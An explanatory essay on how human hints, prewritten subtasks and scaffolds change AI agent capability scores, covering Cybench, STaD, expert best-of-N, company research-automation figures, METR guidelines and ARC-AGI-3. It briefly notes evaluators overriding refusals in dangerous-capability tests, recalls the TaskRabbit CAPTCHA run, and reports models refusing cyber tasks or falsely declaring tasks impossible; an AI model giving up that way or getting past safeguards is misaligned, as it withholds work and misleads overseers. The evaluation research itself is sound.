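At the time, the evaluators let people help an agent that was stuck for reasons that seemed relatively trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. For their next report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, they let people alter the agent's behaviour only to get around a refusal, and nobody helped an agent that was stuck. The exception for refusals makes sense in a test of dangerous abilities, since someone who had stolen the model could train the refusals away.

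People watching a run are badly placed to judge which obstacles are trivial. This supports the stricter rule, even though it seems harsh that an agent could nearly finish a task and then fail because of something very small. The hint in the TaskRabbit run was two sentences long and looks obvious to anyone who knows that a second copy of the model can't see images either. The model had not taken this into account, and without the hint it might have kept delegating the puzzle to copies of itself.

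One critic of the later report argued that the evaluators should have asked whether any agent could ever do each task, given a reasonable number of attempts and some assistance. They had instead tested whether their own agents completed it, sampling once at temperature zero. The critic gave a commercial browser agent a task much like one in the report, finding a company's recent hires and their email addresses, and it succeeded in about 20 minutes. The critic also argued that teams of people and models are worth measuring in their own right, because if an engineer uses a model to improve that same model, the result may be just as dangerous as if the model had done every step alone.

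One of the evaluators replied that the report was meant to set out a method and didn't claim that GPT-4 was incapable of the tasks. They added that solving the pieces of a task is often quite different from solving the whole task autonomously. Both sides have a point. Teams of people and models do matter, but occasional human help during an agent's run is a poor way to measure what those teams can do, because nobody can tell how much the model added. A researcher with $250 and a web browser could have opened the 2Captcha account much faster without GPT-4.

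### Hints in the form of subtasks

When people help only agents that get stuck, each agent receives a different amount of help. Evaluators can avoid this by writing the hints in advance. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses prewritten hints for 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, teams look for weaknesses in a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string called the flag.

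An agent attempts each task in two modes. In unguided mode, it receives only the goal and can take up to 15 steps, each consisting of one command and its output. In subtask mode, it receives a series of questions in a fixed order, with up to five steps and one answer for each. The last question always asks for the flag. This gives three scores:

- Unguided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag without subtasks and 0 if it doesn't.
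- Subtask-guided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag at the last subtask and 0 if it doesn't, whatever it answered before.
- Subtask performance is the fraction of subtasks that the agent answers correctly.

In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 1 for guided performance and 0.8 for the subtasks. It missed only the second question, which asked for the file containing a certain weakness. The third question then named that file. An agent can therefore learn part of the solution from later questions even if it answers earlier ones incorrectly.

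Zhang and Perry's team tested eight models, with one attempt at each task.

| Model | Found the flag, unguided | Found the flag, with subtasks | Subtasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
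| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The subtasks helped surprisingly little. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the eight models together found 31 flags without guidance and 35 with it, out of 320 attempts in each mode. Three models did worse with guidance. Most of these differences are only one task and could easily be chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts per task, both did at least as well with guidance as without it in every scaffold, and at best the success rate rose from 10% to 20%.

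The two modes also have different step limits. With guidance, a task with five subtasks allows 25 steps instead of 15, but no more than five of them for finding the flag itself. An agent that needs ten steps for the last stage can succeed without guidance and fail with it, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the value of the hints alone.

Guidance had a clearer effect on the hardest task that a model could solve. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by the time the first human team took in the competition. Without subtasks, no model solved a task that had taken that team more than 11 minutes. With subtasks, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes, and in the runs with three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken two hours and three minutes. Reporting only that Sonnet could solve a two-hour task would mislead readers, because the human teams had no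 subtasks and so solved a harder problem than Sonnet did.

The third score reflects success on the whole task even less closely. o1-preview answered more subtasks correctly than any other model, but found the flag in only four of 40 tasks.

These results are for models from 2024. The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all the tasks without subtasks, so guided scores on this benchmark are no longer very informative about them.

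### Supplying the answers to some of the steps

Cybench's subtasks point an agent towards the next step but leave it to find the answer. *STaD* (Scaffolded Task Design; An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) supplies the answers to some of the steps to find out where a model goes wrong. "Scaffolding" here is a term from education for temporary support given to a learner, and doesn't refer to the program around a model.

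The method has four stages:

1. A teacher model, gpt-oss-120B, splits a question into K steps and works out the answer to each.
2. The teacher rewrites the question K − 1 times. The first version includes the answer to step one, the next includes the answers to steps one and two, and so on. No version includes the answer to the last step.
3. The researchers keep the question only if the teacher gets the right final answer from every version.
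4. The model under test tries the original question. If it fails, it tries the versions with steps supplied.

The result for each question is k, the smallest number of supplied steps with which the model succeeds. If it needs no help, k = 0. If it fails on every version, k = −1.

One of the questions asks how much a woman earns each day from selling the eggs she doesn't use. This requires adding up the eggs she uses, subtracting them from the total and multiplying by the price. Suppose a model fails on the original question, fails again when told how many eggs she uses, and succeeds when also told how many are left. Then k = 2, and the model seems to have trouble with the subtraction. It may still be able to subtract when that is all it has to do, and the trouble may come from combining steps, as in Sinha and colleagues' running totals.

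An and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Unaided, the models scored 78–94% on school-level maths problems, 25–46% on harder maths and 18–46% on calculations with dates and times. They scored higher on all three sets when given steps. An and colleagues use this rise to sort failures into those that help can fix and those it can't, and don't interpret it as greater ability.

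The table covers 61 date-and-time questions that all take the same five steps. The model converts units, does two calculations with lengths of time, converts the units back and writes the answer in JSON, a structured text format.

| Model | Right without help | Right only with steps supplied | Wrong in every version | Average steps needed, where help worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.5 |
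| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 52% | 2% | 1.9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 59% | 28% | 3.4 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 10% | 59% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 59% | 3.7 |

The two models at the bottom have the same unaided score, but supplied steps let Granite solve nearly twice as many additional questions as Llama. Granite-3.3-8B did much worse than Qwen2.5-7B unaided, yet both solved every question with help. To judge how close a model is to doing a task alone, an evaluator would learn more from these columns than from the unaided scores.

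An and colleagues call a question intractable if a model gets it wrong in every version. This may be too strong, because no version supplies the last step, which in these 61 questions is writing the answer in JSON. When the researchers tested that skill separately, Llama-3.2-3B succeeded only 38% of the time, so it may have failed some of its "intractable" questions because of the format.

The researchers also tested whether the supplied answers caused the improvement. When they replaced the answers with uninformative placeholder text, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% across three models. They conclude that the effect is distinct from information leakage. The test rules out the new wording as the main cause, but a supplied answer helps because it contains information about the final one. The remaining 12% also suggests that a model sometimes succeeds because it sees the question in a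 new form. A model that fails a seven-step question gets up to six more attempts, so some of the successes that the method attributes to help may come from retries.

The split also affects the diagnosis. When the researchers used two different teachers, an average of 3.7 of the five most common trouble spots were the same. Requiring the teacher to answer every version correctly removed about 40% of the harder maths questions, and the rest were probably easier than average. The method always supplies steps from the beginning, so it can't show whether a model given only the third answer would have managed the first two by itself.

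### Charging for an expert's help

Cybench and STaD fix the help in advance. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead gave agents as much help as they needed and counted that help against them. They used this method, called expert best-of-N, for milestones an agent never reached by itself.

Each time the agent has to act, a program samples N possible actions from the model, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability that the model assigns to them. An expert reads down the list and chooses the first action that seems likely to make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the charge is

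log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is based on treating the expert's choice as a message to the agent, with an assumed probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) that the expert picks the i-th action on the list. These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and everything except the initial 1 cancels. A choice with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so choosing the first action carries 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the tenth about 6.8.

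If the choices in a run cost B bits in total, the estimated probability that the agent would have completed the task alone is

P = 2^(−B).

For example, an expert who picks the first action twice and then the third uses about 5.6 bits, which gives an estimate of 1 in 48, or 2%.

The method gives evaluators a figure for a task that the agent never completes, and the figure falls as the agent needs more help. But Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can convert bits into success rates. For example, an easy task might need few bits and a hard one many. If an evaluator adds trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", each step adds at least one bit, even if the agent would always do it correctly, while the success rate hardly changes. After enough of these steps, the two tasks need the same number of bits but still have very different success rates. A formula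 based only on the number of bits would have to give both tasks the same rate.

Changing the assumed probabilities would only reduce the problem. If the expert were assumed to pick the first action 99% of the time, a trivial step would count as 0.014 bits of help, but any other choice would count as at least 6.6 bits. Long tasks would still accumulate bits for steps that needed no help.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to the ten tasks they had used to test milestones. The measured rates below are for runs that got every stage right in order. The last column shows an alternative they proposed.

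| Task | Measured success rate | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 30% | 5.0% | 30% |
| Time to run to the Moon | 20% | 0.0% | 8% |
| Write a number-sequence script and use its output | 72% | 13.8% | 65% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 38% | 1.7% | 36% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 46% | 0.4% | 37% |
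| Analyse a file of food sales | 73% | 5.5% | 70% |
| Find a Fibonacci number and use it twice | 27% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 58% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% | 98% |

Expert best-of-N estimated a 0.4% chance of success for both the puzzle trail and doubling a number, although the agent completed the puzzle trail 46% of the time and the doubling task 96% of the time. The doubling task has eight stages, and counting one bit of help at each stage halves the estimate eight times, to 1 in 256, or 0.4%. All of the help counted on this task therefore seems to have been for steps that the agent could do anyway. The task that the agent almost never completed received a higher estimate, 0.8%. A safety evaluator who relied on these figures would have concluded that the agent could rarely complete the doubling task, when it almost always did.

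The alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio, replaces the charge with a count. The program again samples several actions at each step, but keeps the duplicates. The expert counts how many of them would make progress and then chooses the best one to continue from. If nine out of ten would make progress, the estimated success rate for that step is about 90%. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the steps' rates. A trivial step now costs almost nothing, because nearly every sampled action gets it right. (The calculation still leaves a slight chance of failure when all ten do.)

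This method's estimates came within ten percentage points of the measured rate on eight of the ten tasks. Their average error was eight points, compared with about four for the milestone estimates on the same tasks, so the method isn't an improvement where milestones work. It might be useful for tasks that have no natural milestones, since the expert can judge progress along any route.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Multiplying the rates assumes that any unhelpful action makes the agent fail the task, which lowers the estimate because agents can often recover. The estimate is raised by continuing from the best action each time, since this puts the agent in a better position than it would normally reach. On the freon task, the estimate was less than half the measured rate. The test included only one task with a low success rate. Højmark and colleagues recommended the new ratio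 over expert best-of-N, but judged at the time that only runs of the whole task were reliable enough for critical decisions.

### How AI companies count unaided work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research is done by AI agents without human help. The tasks are real work, and people step in to get it finished, so the companies have to decide afterwards which runs count as unaided.

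In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a task can count as a success even if a person intervened. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for, and OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain. It groups tasks by the time a person would probably need. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

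In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also differ greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

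The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all research tasks of that length. For each task, someone had already decided it was worth doing, separated it from a larger project and described it. None of this counts as help in OpenAI's figure. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

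Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work. In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that people remained involved even as AI automated some parts.

Anthropic uses a looser standard than OpenAI. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself.

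| Company | Figure | Share of what | What counts as help from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% unaided in October | Tasks of two to four hours that researchers gave to agents | Stepping in during the task |
| Anthropic | 26% led by Claude in August | Research and development work, weighted by human working time | Doing most of the task, but not supervising it |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies' models. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude led that task by Anthropic's definition. If any human input counted as help, the engineer's answer alone might make it an aided task.

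A count of interventions also misses help that people give before a run begins, such as the plan in the TaskRabbit prompt. Suppose a company announces that its agents found a new kind of enzyme by searching DNA databases for a day without human intervention. If the first prompt asked for anything unusual in the databases, the agents had to recognise for themselves that the enzyme was interesting, but if it described the kind of enzyme to look for, people supplied an important part of the discovery. To tell these cases apart, outside researchers would need to see the original instructions, any later changes to them, and how people chose this result from the agents' other findings.

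## How much do capability estimates change with the scaffold?

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with one scaffold and 70.3% with another (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The difference came from decisions people made before the runs about what the scaffold would carry from one model call to the next. A count of human interventions would not include these decisions.

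### Which failures may evaluators repair?

When an agent fails, the evaluator has to decide whether the model or the setup caused the failure. METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Class | Example | On practice tasks | On the scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | The scaffold accidentally cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it |
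| Real failure | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it through training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model writes a large block of code straight out instead of building and testing it in steps | Try to fix it, or decide to repair it wherever it appears | Leave it in the first case, repair it in the second |

A spurious failure has a fix that works on nearly any task. According to METR, the signs that a model's habit is a spurious failure include that the mistake keeps recurring in the same direction and that an attentive person with no expert knowledge can spot and correct it. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are has a bad habit, whereas one that misjudges difficulty in both directions probably has poor judgement, which METR counts as a real failure.

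Fixing a tradeoff on one task may hurt performance on others. Telling a model to build and test in small steps would help with the library program, but on other tasks it could make the model check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, which METR also lists as a tradeoff.

Two evaluators testing whether a model can write long code unaided can both follow the guidelines and still report different scores for the same model, depending on which option they choose. An evaluator who takes the second option may step in during the scored test, get the model to work in steps and count the result as a success. One who takes the first may have to record a failure.

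METR's safeguards mostly protect against scores that are too low. If evaluators exclude or rerun some of the runs and the score falls a lot, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test. In the other direction, if the agent scores much higher on the practice tasks than on the scored ones, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the practice tasks.

How a failure is classified also depends on which fixes exist at the time. In 2024, METR counted it as a real failure if a model couldn't compress everything it needed from a long task into its context window. As of late 2026, developers offer general settings that do much of this compression, so the same failure may just mean that the evaluator left a setting off.

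### What the transcripts show

An evaluator can't classify failures from a score alone. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 attempted 71 tasks ten times each. The agents had a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a tool for submitting answers. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. The models came from two developers, and the newest model from each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

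One model, which the institute calls B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. METR would class these failures as spurious, because a little fine-tuning usually removes refusals. If the refusals were spread evenly across tasks, B4 still made about seven genuine attempts at each task, and the refusals would hardly have changed the share of tasks it solved at least once. If they were concentrated on certain tasks, B4 never really tried those tasks, and its score doesn't measure whether it could solve them.

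Three other models tended to give up. They stopped using their tools, declared the task impossible or asked the user for more information. The scaffold answered each such message with a reminder to continue, and the reminders filled the context window. METR lists giving up with tokens to spare as a spurious failure, but a model may also give up because it has run out of ideas. The institute thinks different prompts might have made these models use their tools more, though it hadn't tried this.

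The review also found that the two reasoning models from one developer used hardly any reasoning tokens, even though the institute had set reasoning effort to high for every reasoning model. A report that listed only the settings would have misled readers about what was tested.

### METR's 2024 study

METR made an early attempt to measure how much elicitation matters by running several agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions that needed research. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

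| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same model with more tools and a second model choosing its actions | 38% (±6) |

Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to continue text, for example to make it follow instructions. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's improvements to the agent added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

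The best agent used about twice as many tokens as the others for the same number of steps, because it proposed eight actions at each step and a second model picked one. But success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a higher limit alone would probably not have helped the simpler agents much. The second model had learned from 8,947 human ratings of actions, so people had supplied a good deal of judgement in advance, whereas DeepMind's experts supplied theirs during the task by choosing among an agent's proposed actions.

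METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has had competent post-training. The evidence was thin because METR tried only a limited set of techniques, without full access to the model. METR also expected that a lot of room for improvement remained. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

The gap was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, Python and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and two million tokens, and it solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Better general elicitation can't explain all of this 29-point difference, because the best scaffolds often use more computation and many build in knowledge of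 the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again. Even the simple scaffold gave the agent a short plan for these tasks: find the faulty file, fix it, write a test and run the tests.

### What the adapted setup on ARC-AGI-3 supplied

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into a simple turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try. An agent therefore scores 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, and a score of 70% doesn't mean that it solved 70% of the games.

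ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tests models in two scaffolds. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). Neither addition gives the model information about the games.

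A game of this kind has to be split into steps, because the model must act, wait for the result and act again. The two scaffolds differ in what they pass from one call to the next. In Tower of Hanoi, the next call needs only the positions of the disks, but in a game with unknown rules, the current picture is of little use without the guesses the model has already tested and the reasons for them.

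In July 2026, OpenAI noticed a problem with the official scaffold for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), gives the details. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its earlier moves and short notes but not the plan behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

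The effect was larger still for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

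More computation can't explain the adapter's advantage, because the higher-scoring runs also cost less. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that on games Astra solved in both scaffolds at the same reasoning effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. In the Standard harness, lower reasoning effort raised the total cost because Astra needed more actions to finish a game, and each extra action added model calls.

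Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. If the model wrote no hidden reasoning at that setting, the gain must have come from compaction or from keeping the rest of the conversation, rather than from preserved reasoning. Finding out which would require switching on the adapter's two functions separately. The same question matters for older tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity runs, in which the scaffold passed earlier messages back to the model without the reasoning behind them. The review did not measure how this affected performance.

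The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. In Faisal's report, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored lowest of the three on that harness, at 49.8%, but scored 97.5% with an adapter.

The columns are also easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the company's own figure of 99.9% as a headline result, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of setup.

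### Separating the split from the extra computing

The ARC-AGI-3 comparison is unusually easy to interpret because the better setup cost less. A scaffold that splits a task normally uses more tokens than one-pass generation, and extra tokens can raise a score by themselves. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the benchmark, within a limit of $10,000. A configuration with 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%. If that configuration had also used a new scaffold, a careless evaluator could have credited the scaffold with the whole gain of nearly 12 points.

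Evaluators can avoid this mistake by giving both methods the same number of tokens and using the one-pass method's extra tokens for further attempts. They can also remove one component of the scaffold at a time and let the rest use the freed tokens, or report how many tokens each success took.

In an example with invented numbers, a model attempts 100 programs about as hard as the lending library. The split scaffold prompts it for a plan, has it write one file per call, runs tests that the evaluators supplied, and sends faulty files back for repair.

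| Setup (invented figures) | Tokens per program | Programs completed | Tokens per completed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, one attempt | 50,000 | 20 | 250,000 |
| One pass, eight attempts, tests pick the best | 400,000 | 45 | 890,000 |
| Full split scaffold | 400,000 | 60 | 670,000 |
| Scaffold without the split: write in one pass, then test and repair | 400,000 | 54 | 740,000 |
| Scaffold without the tests: write in parts, then reread | 400,000 | 35 | 1,140,000 |

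The scaffold seems to triple the model's success, from 20 programs in the first row to 60 in the third. But the split run used eight times as many tokens. With that same budget and the same tests, the model reaches 45 by repeatedly starting afresh and 54 by repairing faulty programs instead. The split itself adds the last 6 programs, less than a sixth of the original gain of 40.

Chance alone could also easily produce those 6 points. With 100 programs per setup and independent runs, the difference between two success rates near 60% has a standard error of about seven points. The evaluator would need more programs, or several runs of each, before attributing any of the gain to the split.

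The last row shows why removing components can't divide the credit exactly among them. The scaffold loses 25 programs without the tests, far more than it loses without the split. But the two work together, since a test that finds a faulty file is most useful when the scaffold can replace only that file. The split's share of the credit therefore depends on whether the evaluator adds it before or after the tests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reaches a similar view of a real system, which ran an open model offline on limited hardware and whose agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the system's high scores to many complementary choices in design, training and how the model was run, and not to any single component.

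A single one-pass attempt uses the fewest tokens per success in the table because it completes only the easy programs. It is fairer to compare the tokens used for each additional success. The split scaffold completed 40 more programs with 35 million more tokens, or 875,000 per additional program, while eight one-pass attempts used 1.4 million per additional program. Money is often a better unit than tokens, since developers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against the cost per task for this kind of comparison.

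If the evaluator allows each scaffold one attempt, the split scaffold wins by 60 to 20. Allowing equal numbers of attempts is the right comparison when a failed attempt has consequences, such as a locked account. When a failed attempt only uses up tokens, giving each scaffold the same token budget is fairer.

The token budget can also change the result. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, but agents on the MirrorCode benchmark can now use up to ten billion. A method that does worse than another with a small budget may do better with a large one, as writing separate functions did in the experiments by Decugis and colleagues. More than one budget is therefore worth testing.

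### Does the best scaffold give the truest estimate?

One position is that evaluators should always judge a model by its results with the best scaffold anyone can build. The network's weights are the same in every scaffold, so if the model succeeds in one, its failures in others result from how it was tested. This argument is strong in safety testing, because someone who misuses a model can pick any scaffold.

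The opposing view is that when a scaffold is built for one task, its designers work out how to approach the task and write that approach into the program, leaving the model to carry it out. If the designers do enough of this work, the score measures their understanding of the task, as the million perfect moves in Tower of Hanoi did.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games are a good test of both views, because the same model played in three quite different scaffolds.

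| What Sol was given | Score |
|---|---|
| The official scaffold | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, a scaffold built for these games | 95.4% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness designed to make a model play like a physicist. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. Whenever Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues also reran that game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, so part of the gain came from retries.

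The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is evidence of the model's own ability, because the two settings work for any long task and the official scaffold had lacked something the model could use. By METR's rule, the lower score reflected a spurious failure. The rise to 95.4% is harder to interpret. It shows that Sol can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plan with them if a scaffold organises the work, but not whether Sol would have thought of this approach itself, which ARC-AGI-3 exists largely to test. The 38.3% is therefore the figure to use for how well Sol copes with unfamiliar problems, while the 95.4% is the right one for assessing misuse.

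Results from GPT-6 Astra, tested a few weeks later, give some support to the first position. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It did for itself much of what Schema's designers had built into their scaffold. If this is common, a score from a task-specific scaffold can be an early sign of what the next model will do in a general one. However, this is a single, rather striking case.

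As a compromise, François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI-3, accepts general-purpose settings if the developer did not create them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers, The Decoder reports. Companies may then use different settings. Chollet admits this could be a problem for comparisons but finds it acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, recommends that evaluators elicit each model's capabilities properly and also test all models by consistent procedures. A single scaffold can't do both on ARC-AGI-3, because the one that treats every model identically hides a third or more of what some of them can do. ARC Prize responds by publishing both scores, which seems right, provided readers compare each score only with others from the same kind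 of setup.

### A forecast from 2025

If scaffolds matter this much, forecasts of agents' future capabilities have to allow for them. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026. They assumed their own simple scaffold for the low-elicitation forecast and the best scaffolds in public use for the high-elicitation one.

They first predicted how a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, would rise with its release date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the score on each benchmark. The predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, the set of security challenges, they were 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put much less work into scaffolds for it.

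On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast was roughly right and the low-elicitation forecast was far too low. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% with a simple scaffold that had only a command line and a file editor, and 82.0% with several parallel attempts and a method for choosing among them. The simple-scaffold score was 23 points above the low-elicitation forecast, four months early. High elicitation added about five points in Anthropic's results, compared with 33 in the forecast.

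On Cybench, both forecasts seem to have been too cautious, given that the strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all the tasks without subtasks.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned about the most likely reason. Nearly all the models behind their forecast came from before developers trained models to reason at length, and the researchers expected that this training might make progress faster than predicted. Sonnet 4.5 had a large budget for written reasoning. Models of its generation had also learned to look for a fault, write a test and try again without the scaffold prompts that had counted as elicitation in early 2025.

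Scaffolds still matter. A year after Sonnet 4.5, switching between two general scaffolds changed Gemini 4 Argon's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 48 points. Repairing software in a terminal is close to what developers train their models to do, and a simple scaffold gives a model nearly everything it needs for that. The ARC-AGI-3 games, however, were unfamiliar, and the standard scaffold removed reasoning that the models had learned to rely on.
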